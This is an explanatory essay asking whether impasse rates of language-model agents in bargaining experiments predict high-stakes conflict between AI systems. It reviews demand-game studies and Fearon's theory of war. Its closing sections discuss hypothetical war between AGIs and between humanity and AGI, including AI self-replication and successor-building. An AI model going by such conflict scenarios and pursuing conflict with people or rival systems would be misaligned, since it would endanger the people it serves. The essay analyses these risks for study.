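# Do laboratory impasse rates predict high-stakes conflict between AI systems?

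## What does a laboratory impasse rate measure, and what would it have to predict?

An impasse rate is the share of bargaining encounters in an experiment that end without agreement. To measure it for AI models, researchers put two of them into a small or imaginary dispute over a price, a sum of points or a right of way. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), for instance, driving agents that run on language models bargained 1,080 times and failed to agree in 330 cases, a rate of 30.6%. After an impasse, each side gets its disagreement payoff, which is whatever the rules give it when bargaining fails.

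A laboratory impasse rate like 30.6% would matter much more if it helped predict what happens when AI systems that control freight, power grids or weapons get into a dispute. Nobody can safely test that directly, and whether the laboratory rate is a reasonable substitute depends first on what it measures.

### The demand game

The simplest bargaining experiment is the demand game, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1953. Two players can split a prize of 100. One demands x and the other demands y, without seeing each other's choice. If x + y is at most 100, each player gets what it demanded, and nobody gets the remainder. If x + y is more than 100, each gets its disagreement payoff, which experimenters usually set at zero.

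Suppose the two players' demands add up to exactly the prize of 100, say 70 and 30. If the first player lowers its demand to 69, it gets 69. If it raises its demand to 71, the total comes to 101 and it gets nothing. Either change leaves it worse off, and the same goes for the second player. Game theorists call a pair of choices an equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. The same reasoning applies to other ways of dividing the 100, such as 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand the whole 100, even though both then get nothing, because neither can get anything by changing only its own demand.

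The theory therefore leaves the players with many stable outcomes and no way to choose among them. One player may demand an even split and the other 60 to 40 in its own favour. They fail to agree, even though they know the rules, the prize and each other's wishes, because neither knew what the other would demand. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, treats this kind of coordination problem as central to bargaining. Real negotiators trade offers and messages, but Crawford argues that if delay before a deadline does little harm, the outcome depends only on the lowest share each side will accept when time runs out. Those two minimum shares work just like the demands in the game.

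People do fail in this way. Crawford describes experiments from the late 1970s and early 1980s in which Alvin Roth and his collaborators had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets by exchanging proposals over computer terminals. Typically, one player's tickets gave a chance at $5 and the other's a chance at $20. Everyone knew how many tickets there were and that both players wanted more of them, yet 8% to 33% of encounters ended in disagreement, depending on the experimental condition. Disagreement was most common when both players knew enough to defend more than one split as fair (50 tickets each, or 80 for the $5 player and 20 for the other so that both could expect the same money), or when it was not common knowledge who knew what.

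Players' opening demands also depend partly on what they are used to, which an experimenter can choose. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) had groups of 12 people play a version of the demand game for a chance at $10. Players got nothing if they disagreed, and there was slight uncertainty about which pairs of demands were compatible. Ten practice rounds against a computer programmed to settle on one of four conventions were enough to start a group near that convention. Over the next 40 games, two of the four conventions broke down, and the groups drifted towards equilibria of the game they were playing.

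### The same average demand, different rates

If both players always ask for 50, the impasse rate is 0. Now let each ask for 40 or 60 with equal chance, independently of the other. Four combinations are equally likely:

| First player | Second player | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 80 | Agreement, 20 left over |
| 40 | 60 | 100 | Agreement |
| 60 | 40 | 100 | Agreement |
| 60 | 60 | 120 | Impasse |

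The average demand is still 50, but the impasse rate is now 25%, so the average demand does not determine the impasse rate. The average player now takes home 35 instead of 50.

Knowing how often each player makes each demand is not enough to determine the impasse rate. Suppose one player asks for 60 and the other for 40, and they swap roles half the time. Each player makes each demand half the time, and they never fail to agree. If they instead always ask for the same amount, each can still make each demand half the time, but they fail whenever both ask for 60, which is half the time. An impasse rate therefore describes a pair of players in a particular design, and nobody can work it out by studying one player alone.

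A positive impasse rate also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Suppose each player asks for 60 one time in three and for 40 otherwise. Asking for 40 always yields 40. Asking for 60 succeeds two times in three, so it also averages 40, and every other demand does worse. Neither player can do better by changing strategy, yet one encounter in nine ends in impasse because both ask for 60.

Researchers who study AI models often publish the models' demands but not how often they failed to agree. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models play 38 games, including the demand game, with 100 tokens to divide and nothing for either side if the demands added up to more than that. When the models played each other, their average demands clustered between 32% and 51% of the prize. They may nearly always have agreed,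 but Affonso's measures for the bargaining games are the size of the demands and their spread within a trial, which aren't enough to work out how many pairs asked for too much.

A raw impasse rate can also mislead because some encounters ought to end in impasse. If a buyer will pay at most 80 and a seller will take no less than 90, no price suits both, and the right move is to walk away. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test in which AI agents haggle with a programmed counterpart, scores these cases separately from those in which a deal is possible. Without that separation, a flawless negotiator would have an impasse rate of 20% in a design where a fifth of the encounters allow no deal. Among the 13 agents tested, the leading models were at or near the maximum share of deals reached, but they still differed in how much of the gain they kept, how well they judged the other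 side and how reliably they obeyed the rules. A low impasse rate may come from skill or from giving way, since a player in the demand game who always asks for 1 will almost never see an impasse.

### What a standoff looks like

Unlike a game, a standoff is a dispute between parties that control real resources and can impose real losses on each other if they do not settle. AI systems have begun to work in settings where standoffs happen. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) noted that AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle, and expected their use to spread to energy management, transport networks and other infrastructure. They call a failure to cooperate "conflict" when the agents have different goals and "miscoordination" when the agents have the same goal. The demand game has some features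 of both, because the players want different things but can fail to agree simply because their expectations don't match.

In one hypothetical case, a storm has closed half of a port, and two AI agents that run logistics for rival retailers each want most of the remaining berths. Either can hurt the other by booking trucks and warehouse space it does not need. In another, two states have handed part of their air defence to AI systems. Patrols from both sides have entered a disputed zone, and each system must decide, or advise an officer, whether to pull back.

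| | Demand game | Rival logistics agents | Rival defence systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Points in a prompt, or a few dollars | Spoiled cargo, lost customers | Lives and territory |
| Fallback if talks fail | Usually zero, and both know it | Another port, a slower route, a lawsuit | The expected result of fighting |
| Information | Both know the prize and the rules | Each hides its stock levels and deadlines | Each hides its strength and the losses it would bear |
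| Repetition | One round, or a fixed number | Daily, with no set end | Rare, and one outcome can shift the balance for the next |
| Enforcement | The experimenter pays out at once | Contracts and courts | No authority above the two states |

Enforcement is the easiest row to overlook. In the demand game, two compatible demands form an agreement that nobody can break afterwards, whereas two defence systems that both signal a withdrawal have settled nothing until both have withdrawn. The two right-hand columns also differ considerably. The logistics agents meet daily and can sue, so their situation is closer to a repeated laboratory game with a referee than to that of the defence systems. "High stakes" therefore covers different settings, and a laboratory result might apply to one of these cases but not the other.

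### Level, ranking and direction

The problem is one of external validity, the degree to which a result found in one setting, population and task holds in another. *External Validity* (2015), a paper on carrying causal findings across populations, quotes two definitions. The methodologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley asked in 1963 to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises. The economist Charles Manski's 2007 definition is stricter, requiring outcomes in the experiment to have the same distribution as outcomes in the real programme.

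The population of AI models keeps changing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a finding about one model version on a narrow task may not transfer to a different model. Differences between models can be large. In games where players can cooperate or betray each other, Affonso reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and its later GPT-5 Nano 1.5%.

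"Does the impasse rate carry over?" can mean any of these:

- Transfer of level: the same rate appears in the new setting. Models that fail in 25% of laboratory games also fail in 25% of standoffs.
- Transfer of ranking: the same models are the more conflict-prone. Model A fails more often than model B in the laboratory, and in standoffs too.
- Transfer of direction: the same change raises or lowers conflict. Letting agents exchange messages before they make their demands reduces failure in both places.

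If the level carried over for every model under every condition, the ranking and direction would too, but they can carry over even when the level does not. Suppose model A fails in 30% of laboratory games and model B in 10%, while in standoffs they fail in 3% and 1%. As forecasts, the laboratory figures would be ten times too high, but a port authority that used them to decide which model to license would still choose correctly. If messages cut model A's failures from 30% to 20% in the laboratory and from 3% to 2% in standoffs, the authority would also be right to require messages.

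In machine learning, rankings can hold even when absolute scores don't. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, discuss a well-known example, ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs. When another team rebuilt the test using the original procedure, the programs did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that claims about rankings have better support than claims about absolute scores.

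It is doubtful how far that comfort extends to bargaining. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compared how models ranked on a benchmark's own questions with how they ranked on other questions retrieved for the same use. Rankings were mostly stable within the original benchmark, but agreement between the two sets was often much weaker, and sometimes close to zero or negative. Affonso found something similar across games. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, did not ask for less when bargaining.

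Bargaining also raises a difficulty that photographs do not, because a model's impasse rate depends on its opponent. Suppose model F always asks for 50 and model M asks for 40 or 60 with equal chance. Against an opponent that always asks for 50, F never fails and M fails half the time. Against one that always asks for 60, M still fails half the time but F always fails. The ranking reverses even though the stakes, rules and models are the same. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues give every agent the same programmed counterparts, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a result was due to the agent or its counterpart. This makes the comparison fair, but the ranking still holds only for counterparts of that sort.

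The direction of an effect can carry over from the laboratory under weaker conditions than its size can. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, write an outcome Y as a function of everything that affects it, Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ), where X₁ is what the experimenter varies. For the size of X₁'s effect to carry over, Y must be linear in X₁, and the effect of X₁ must be separable from the other causes. For the direction to carry over, Y need only move in one direction as X₁ rises, as long as the other causes do not reverse the relationship. An impasse rate will rarely meet the stricter conditions, if only because it cannot fall below zero. For example, a change that takes 15 percentage points off a rate of 25% cannot do the same to a rate of 2%.

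Even the economists Steven Levitt and John List, whose criticism of laboratory experiments Kessler and Vesterlund were answering, thought qualitative findings were likely to generalise. Levitt and List had named five differences between the laboratory and the field (scrutiny, anonymity, context, stakes and the population studied). On this argument, a difference threatens a claim about the direction of an effect only if it is strong enough to reverse that direction.

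That is a real possibility for standoffs because so many rows of the table change at once. For example, players in the demand game have little to discuss except what each intends to ask for, so messages should help them make compatible demands. Two defence systems could instead use messages to issue ultimatums.

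## How often do AI models fail to agree in the laboratory, and how steady is the figure?

In recent experiments, AI models have failed to agree in as few as 0.4% of encounters and as many as 98%. Most of this range comes from how the researchers set up the dispute. One small model had rates of 0.4% and 69%, depending on the goal in its instructions.

### Demand games without an impasse rate

In two large studies, models played almost exactly the demand game, but neither study focused on impasse. In Affonso's study, 16 mostly low-cost models met in every possible pairing, five times each. Each meeting lasted ten rounds, and both players could see all earlier demands. Average demands ranged from 32% to 41% of the prize for Anthropic's models and were higher for OpenAI's newest models.

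These averages do not show how often pairs failed to agree, but Affonso has published the choices from each round, so anyone could count the failures, which are the rounds where the two demands added up to more than 100.

The same study offers limited evidence about head-on clashes, because it included the game of chicken. In this game, two drivers speed towards each other, and they crash unless at least one swerves. Of the 25 models, 20 kept going in fewer than 9% of rounds. If two such models chose independently, they would crash in less than 1% of rounds (0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081). However, an opponent that expects a model to swerve can safely keep going every time.

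In the second study, *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) took 23 models that anyone can download and had all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself, divide an imaginary dollar five times. After every round, each player saw the other's demand and the reasoning behind it, but this did not always lead to agreement in the next round. In one game, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium asked for 40 cents and Google's Gemma-3-1B for 50, so both got what they asked for. In the next round, Phi asked for 45 cents and Gemma for 75, so neither got anything.

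Potter and colleagues measured how much money each player had after five rounds, which reflects impasses only indirectly. For example, two players would average 80 cents a round between them if they each asked for 40 cents every time and never failed to agree, or if they split the dollar evenly in four rounds and failed to agree in the fifth.

Potter and colleagues found that earnings depend on which models are paired. They fed the same texts to both models in a pair, compared the resulting internal activity, and scored its similarity from 0 to 1. The scores ranged from about 0.11 to 0.92. An increase from 0 to 1 was associated with 14% to 30% higher earnings, depending on the texts.

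When Potter and colleagues controlled for the gap between the two players' demands, the similarity of the models still had a clear effect on impasse, and the gap did not. A tendency for similar models to ask for similar amounts therefore does not explain the result. Similar demands would not be enough to avoid impasse anyway, since two players who both ask for 60 get nothing.

Researchers often put copies of one model on every side of a dispute. If similar models do better together, such experiments may understate how often models from different developers would fail to agree. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos tested seven frontier models (the most capable of their time). They found that a model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself when the other's choices matched its own. Being a copy seems to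 have mattered only because it implied similar choices.

### The effect of instructions

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* reports an overall impasse rate of 30.6%, which means little without the details of the experiment. One agent bargained for all the self-driving cars on a road and the other for all the cars with human drivers. Both ran on Gemma3-12B, a small model from Google. They had up to five rounds to divide the road space, and in each round both sent a demand and a message. They reached agreement as soon as their combined demands fit within the available space.

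The researchers told each agent either to get as much road as possible for its own side or to seek a fair division. The reported agreement rates work out as follows:

| Who received the "fair" instruction | Impasses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 187 of 270 | 69% |
| Only the agent for human drivers | 101 of 270 | 37% |
| Only the agent for self-driving cars | 41 of 270 | 15% |
| Both agents | 1 of 270 | 0.4% |

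The overall rate is the average of these four rows, so it would have been quite different if the researchers had run more of one kind of bargain than another.

The 22-point gap between the two middle rows may come from the agents' roles, the wording of the prompts, or both, and these data can't separate the two effects. When only the agent for human drivers was instructed to be fair, its opponent was instructed to take as much road as possible "even if this harms" the other side. In the reverse case, the prompt referred only to reducing the other side's share.

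Background facts also had an uneven effect. In half of the bargains, both agents received a paragraph about traffic, which explained, among other things, that human drivers need larger safety gaps. When only the agent for human drivers was told to be fair, 45% of bargains ended in impasse with this paragraph, compared with 30% without it. The paragraph may have given each side a better argument for a larger share, much as Roth's human subjects disagreed more when they could defend more than one split as fair. But it made little difference under the other instructions, so this explanation is only a guess.

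The agents failed to agree most often when there were equal numbers of human-driven and self-driving cars, even though an even split was the obvious answer. They failed in 42.5% of those bargains, compared with 26.7% when human drivers were more numerous and 31.5% when self-driving cars were.

Extra rounds gave the agents time to concede, but also to escalate. Two of the negotiations that the researchers describe in detail began with demands adding up to 105% of the road. In one, both agents gave a little ground and settled in the second round. In the other, the total rose every round until it reached 142%. In all 330 failed bargains, at least one agent responded to pressure or dismissal by raising its demand, compared with only 2.7% of successful ones. However, failed bargains lasted longer, which left more time for such a response.

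Failing to agree also did the two sides fairly little harm. After an impasse, each side received road space in proportion to its number of cars, so the two fallback shares added up to the whole road. The value of a deal shrank by 10% per round, and the fallback shrank by as much as a deal in round five, the last round. By then, no deal could make both sides better off than the fallback, because whatever one gained the other lost. The loss from impasse came from the delay, which removed 34% of the value of an immediate deal (1 − 0.9⁴), whereas impasse in the demand game removes all of the value.

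### When selfish instructions change little

Telling a model to look after itself does not always cause so many clashes. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested two of OpenAI's downloadable models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, on a game called the Bargaining Table. The board holds disks of different values and a square for each player. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree about a disk, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. Any set of choices in which the players agree on every disk is an equilibrium.

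The models played against choices that university students had made in an earlier experiment. Aharon and colleagues report that GPT-oss-120B avoided disputes about as well as a program that gives each disk to the nearest player.

The payoffs make it possible to put a number on this. Two players who claim every disk lose 20.8 points each over the ten games, so the disks must be worth 104 points in total. If the players dispute a share c of that value, they jointly gain 104(1 − c) from the other disks and jointly lose 40% of the disputed value:

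Joint payoff = 104(1 − c) − 0.4 × 104c = 104(1 − 1.4c)

GPT-oss-120B and the students earned 60.6 points between them, so they disputed about 30% of the value. Pairs of students earned 51.5 points, so they disputed about 36%. The smaller GPT-oss-20B did worse than the student pairs, at about 39%.

Aharon and colleagues also told the models to maximise their own payoff. The disputed share rose only from about 30% to 31% for the larger model, and from 39% to 44% for the smaller one. A program that claimed every disk for itself disputed 53%. Disputes lose points for a selfish player too, which is apparently why the larger model's share barely changed.

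The contrast with the driving agents probably has several causes. In the Bargaining Table, only one side received the selfish instruction, disputes carried a penalty, and the positions of the disks suggested who should get what. Giving the GPT-oss models more time to reason did not reliably raise either side's payoff.

Ferraz, Oláh and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, gave 17 models prompts describing more or less ruthless personalities. The models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The prompts changed how responders wrote about fairness but hardly affected which offers they accepted. A personality description may matter less than a stated goal.

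Incidental details of a prompt, such as the order of a list, can also affect whether models agree. In a separate test, Aharon and colleagues asked models to pick the same item from a list as an unseen partner. The models often chose the first item, on the assumption that another model would do the same. That works only if both see the list in the same order. *More at Stake* (2026) reports that the language of the prompt and the incentives on offer affect play too.

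### Who makes the offer and who can block it

The highest impasse rates come from *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026). Three copies of a model each represented a different group, with instructions to get the best result for that group. One copy publicly requested a plan. Another, the proposer, chose a single plan to offer, and then all three voted. If any copy voted no, each group got a fallback payoff.

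In one game, the fallback was worth 41 points to the proposer's group and 42 to each of the others. The requester asked for a plan worth 51 to the proposer, 58 to itself and 60 to the third group. The proposer instead offered a plan worth 77, 33 and 71. The requester voted no, so everyone got the fallback. Another plan on the list, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have given the proposer more than the requested plan and left everyone better off than the fallback.

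In Ali's games, the impasse rate depended heavily on what the proposer was told. Ali ran 60 games with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B model, reminding the proposer each time that its offer needed three yes votes. Only 6 games ended in agreement, an impasse rate of 90%. When Ali repeated the games but also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 ended in agreement and the impasse rate fell to 48%. In an earlier set of 60 games, a similar change had raised the number of agreements from 1 to 37.

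The failures in the later games came from the proposer's choice of offer. Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. Two of the four plans in each game would have helped everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have failed about half the time. Without the extra numbers, the model failed far more often than that.

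Changing the voting rule had an equally large effect. Ali had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play two versions each of 12 games in which three groups' interests conflicted. When offers needed only a majority, 9 of 24 failed. When they needed a unanimous vote, 22 of 24 failed. But majority voting reduced impasses by letting two groups impose a loss on the third. All 15 deals that passed by majority left one group worse off than the fallback, whereas the two unanimous deals helped everyone.

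Here are the main rates side by side:

| Dispute | Players | Opportunity to agree | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road space, both told to be fair | Two copies of Gemma3-12B | Up to five rounds, with messages | 0.4% |
| Road space, both told to get the most | Two copies of Gemma3-12B | Up to five rounds, with messages | 69% |
| Disks on a board | GPT-oss-120B and students | One simultaneous choice | 30% of the value |
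| Majority vote | Three copies of GPT-4.1 | One final offer | 38% |
| Unanimous vote | Three copies of GPT-4.1 | One final offer | 92% |
| Unanimous vote, with a reminder | Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B | One final offer | 90% |
| Unanimous vote, with a reminder and the number of groups that gain | Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B | One final offer | 48% |

Averaging these rates or ranking the models by them would make no sense, because no two models faced the same dispute. Comparisons within each experiment are more informative. Changes to goals, voting rules and the information given to a proposer each moved the same model's rate by 40 percentage points or more. The effect of messages is harder to judge because the driving agents could always exchange them. All of these players knew what each outcome was worth, unlike a buyer and seller who hide their limits from each other.

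### How steady is the figure?

Even when the design stays the same, a rate can be uncertain because researchers ran too few trials. This is a minor problem for the driving agents, whose 1,080 bargains give the overall rate a margin of error of about three percentage points. It is a bigger problem for the most capable models. The nine frontier models in Affonso's study played only against programmed opponents, and only once against each opponent in each game, so the study has no demand games between two frontier models and only a few for any one of them.

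Small samples are especially unhelpful when failures are rare. If a model reaches agreement in all 20 games, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of no failures in 20 games (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The difference between 0% and 14% would matter a great deal for two air-defence systems.

More trials cannot solve the other problem, which is that developers keep replacing their models. Affonso compared how often successive versions cooperated in ten games, including the prisoner's dilemma:

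| Family | Oldest version | Next version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

In tests of the oldest versions, OpenAI's small models appeared far more cooperative than Google's. Two generations later the reverse was true, so the ranking of companies was no more stable than the impasse rates.

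Even minor model updates came with large changes in cooperation. The rate fell from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rose from 23.0% in GPT-5.3 to 48.4% in GPT-5.4. These figures come from fewer games, but both changes are larger than the margins of error can explain.

In Affonso's study, Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%, which Affonso takes as a sign that the company's more capable models cooperate more. But the Haiku models also played against other AI models, some of which hardly ever cooperated, while the larger models played only against programmed opponents. This difference in opponents may explain part of the gap, but the models themselves also seem to differ. When its opponent had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

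An average over many rounds can also be a poor guide to any single round. Players in these games knew that round ten was the last, when nobody could punish a betrayal. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, whereas people typically do so only 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not have applied the logic of a final round. A standoff that both sides expect to be their last encounter is more like round ten than like the average.

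This evidence doesn't prove that impasse rates change as much as cooperation does. In Affonso's data, cooperation and demands were unrelated, and average demands varied much less between models than cooperation did, so a forecaster might hope that bargaining is steadier than cooperation.

Steady demands do not guarantee a steady impasse rate, because the demand game ends in impasse whenever the two demands total more than 100. Suppose that one version of a model always demands 50 and the next always demands 51. The average demand has barely changed, but while two copies of the old version always agree, the new version fails to agree with either the old version or a copy of itself. The average demands that Affonso reports range from 32% to 51%, on both sides of the 50% threshold above which two equal demands fail.

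It is also unclear whether the demands would change with different prompts. Affonso planned to test other cover stories, goals and personalities, but did not run those tests at scale.

All this limits how far ahead we can forecast from an impasse rate. A forecast about standoffs two years from now concerns models that do not exist yet, and even the newest models in Affonso's study already have successors. A port authority could test one version of a model and refuse to update it, but the impasse rate depends on both players, and the authority cannot control when the other side updates its model.

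## Why would two rational parties fight when a deal would leave both better off?

In the driving and voting experiments, the causes of failure were visible, such as an instruction to take as much road as possible or an offer that left one group worse off. Political scientists and economists have proposed reasons why states fail to agree. If the same reasons explain the laboratory failures, a laboratory impasse rate is more likely to predict standoffs.

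Their list starts from the puzzle of why two sides go to war when both lose something by fighting. Both would do better to agree at once on the terms the war would eventually produce. Careful leaders who will themselves suffer from a war sometimes fight anyway, so foolish leaders, or leaders who leave the suffering to others, may explain some wars but not all.

### The bargaining range

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a costly lottery. Suppose that sides A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and that the winner of a fight takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost A 10 and B 15. On average, they can expect:

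A's value of fighting = 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

B's value of fighting = 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25

These are their disagreement payoffs. A prefers any deal that gives it more than 50. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 25, so A must get less than 75. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 75 to a fight, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. The range is 25 wide, the sum of the two costs (10 + 15), because agreeing saves what a fight would destroy. If the whole prize counts as 1, A wins with probability p, and the costs are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B.

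Unequal strength does not remove the range. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.7, the range would move to between 60 and 85 but still be 25 wide. The costs are measured relative to how much each side values the prize, so a side that cares little about the prize has a high cost of fighting even if it would suffer little damage.

Under three assumptions from Fearon, some deal is better for both sides than war. First, there is a true probability that A would win, even if the sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side is risk-seeking, so each likes getting half the prize for sure at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the sides can divide the prize finely. If these hold, an explanation of war has to show why the sides didn't reach such a deal. Fearon argues that several popular explanations fail to do this. For example, the lack of a world government explains why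 nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they would choose a destructive fight over a deal that is better for both.

A deal inside the range may still be bad for one side. B would accept 26 rather than fight, even if the whole 100 had belonged to B before A arrived. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining between people and AI guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, which can be less than it had before they met. Peace between two AI systems could likewise mean that one of them had given in.

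### How rational sides miss the range

The sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose A still puts its own chance at 0.6, but B puts its own at 0.7. A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 55, so satisfying both would take 105, and there is only 100 to divide. With these costs, no deal satisfies both once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.25.

Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them how strong it was, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them counter the plan.

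Fearon says that private information causes war only when a side also has a reason to misstate it. Otherwise, the two sides could share what they know and settle. But a side that seems stronger or more willing to fight gets a better deal, so its claims are hard to trust. In Fearon's basic model, A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A doesn't know B's costs of fighting, its best demand often carries some risk of war. Letting B make a costless announcement beforehand does not reduce the risk, at least if A does not pick its demand at random. B would make the announcement that led A to demand least, regardless of its real costs, so A would learn nothing. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders expected Russia to bluster and discounted the warning. Mobilising troops is more convincing, because a less determined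 state would be afraid to do it, but it can also make war more likely.

Rational sides can also fight when neither has any secrets. In a commitment problem, a deal would help both sides, but at least one of them will later gain by breaking it, and nothing can hold that side to its word. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a duel. Each would prefer still more to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them.

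A large advantage for whoever attacks first can create this problem between states. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A can then expect 65 from a surprise attack (75 − 10), and B can expect 40 (55 − 15). A deal that kept both from attacking would have to give them a total of 105, but there is only 100 to divide. Many divisions would still leave both better off than a war they started together, but under any of them at least one side would gain by attacking first. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals that both prefer to war, which makes other problems harder to solve.

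Commitment problems also arise when power is shifting, because a rising side cannot bind itself to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Sometimes the deal itself would shift power. The Winter War began in 1939 after Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more.

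Finally, some prizes, such as a throne, may be impossible to divide. Fearon accepts that this could lead to war but doubts that it explains many wars, because the sides can usually add money or another issue to the deal, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. But the loser of a draw might refuse to hand over the prize. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems for this sort of reason.

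### Leaders, coalitions and irrational wars

*The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009), a survey of this research, adds two causes to Fearon's three. One is that the leader who decides on war may have different interests from the country. The leader may expect more of the glory and less of the danger. A country may even prefer a leader more warlike than its citizens, because such a leader can extract better deals, though this also raises the risk of war.

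An AI system that negotiates for a company or state is in a similar position to such a leader. Its owner might tell it to be tougher than the owner is. Such instructions can greatly change the impasse rate, as the driving agents showed.

The other addition is that disputes between three or more sides can have no stable agreement, even if the sides have no secrets and can enforce their deals. Suppose three countries have equal strength and resources, and any two could defeat the third with few losses. Under any agreement, at least one country gets a third or more of the total, and the other two could do better by attacking it and sharing what it has. Ali's majority votes were slightly like this, because two groups could impose a loss on the third.

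The cause of a war also affects how long it lasts. Jackson and Morelli point out that fighting reveals how strong each side is, so a war caused by uncertainty about strength can end in a deal once both sides have learned enough. A war caused by a commitment problem may go on until one side wins or the losses become unbearable. Powell likewise argues that private information is a poor explanation of long wars. An impasse rate is the same whether the failures are brief or ruinous, so two models with the same rate could do very different amounts of harm.

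Jackson and Morelli discuss wars whose causes are not rational in this sense, such as religion, revenge and the wish to destroy an ethnic group. They think people often overrate these motives, and that bargaining failures partly explain the Crusades and the Thirty Years' War. But nobody can bargain with a leader who believes he is only carrying out divine orders. Two rational sides can also end up at war because each fears the other is irrational. Each may arm as a precaution, then treat the other's weapons as a reason to arm further.

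Misjudgement may matter more than any of these reasons. If leaders were good at learning from private information, an enemy's refusal to back down should make them less confident of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way during a crisis.

### Would advanced AI avoid these failures?

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies and extends Fearon's list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. It lists four sources of conflict: private information, inability to commit, miscoordination, and preferences that make conflict attractive. Advanced AI has the clearest advantages over people in handling the first two.

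Software can be copied and inspected. Clifton suggests that two AGIs could each copy themselves, let the copies examine each other, and have them report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. Japan could have used such a method in 1904, when it needed to prove its strength without revealing its plans. Simpler disclosure would sometimes be enough. If strength is easy to prove, the strongest systems will prove it, then the next strongest will want to show that they are not weak, and so on until others take silence as a sign of weakness.

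Two AGIs could commit to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. Neither would then have to trust the other to keep its word, provided that each could check the successor and hand over real control to it.

Clifton gives three reasons why such methods might fail:

- Making a system easy to inspect may take time and effort, and a system that spends them could fall behind its rival.
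- AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they are able to inspect each other or design successors.
- The willingness of a very complex system to fight may be too hard to summarise or verify.

The second of these is the most pressing for the systems people are deploying now, because a logistics agent can book trucks it doesn't need without any special insight into its rival.

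Goldstein is more pessimistic in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AGI. Goldstein argues that the two sides would probably disagree about who would win, because test scores do not translate into odds of victory, AI systems may behave unpredictably in new conditions, and there would be no earlier wars to learn from. The balance of power could also shift quickly and in jumps, particularly if AI systems improved themselves.

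Goldstein's third argument is about limits within a war. Each side may hold back from using poison gas or bombing cities because it expects the other to do the same, and such limits rely on obvious parallels between the sides. People and AI may lack these parallels, since an AI system may have no cities or civilians. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. Both sides do best when both hold back, but a side that expects its opponent to fight without limits does better by doing the same.

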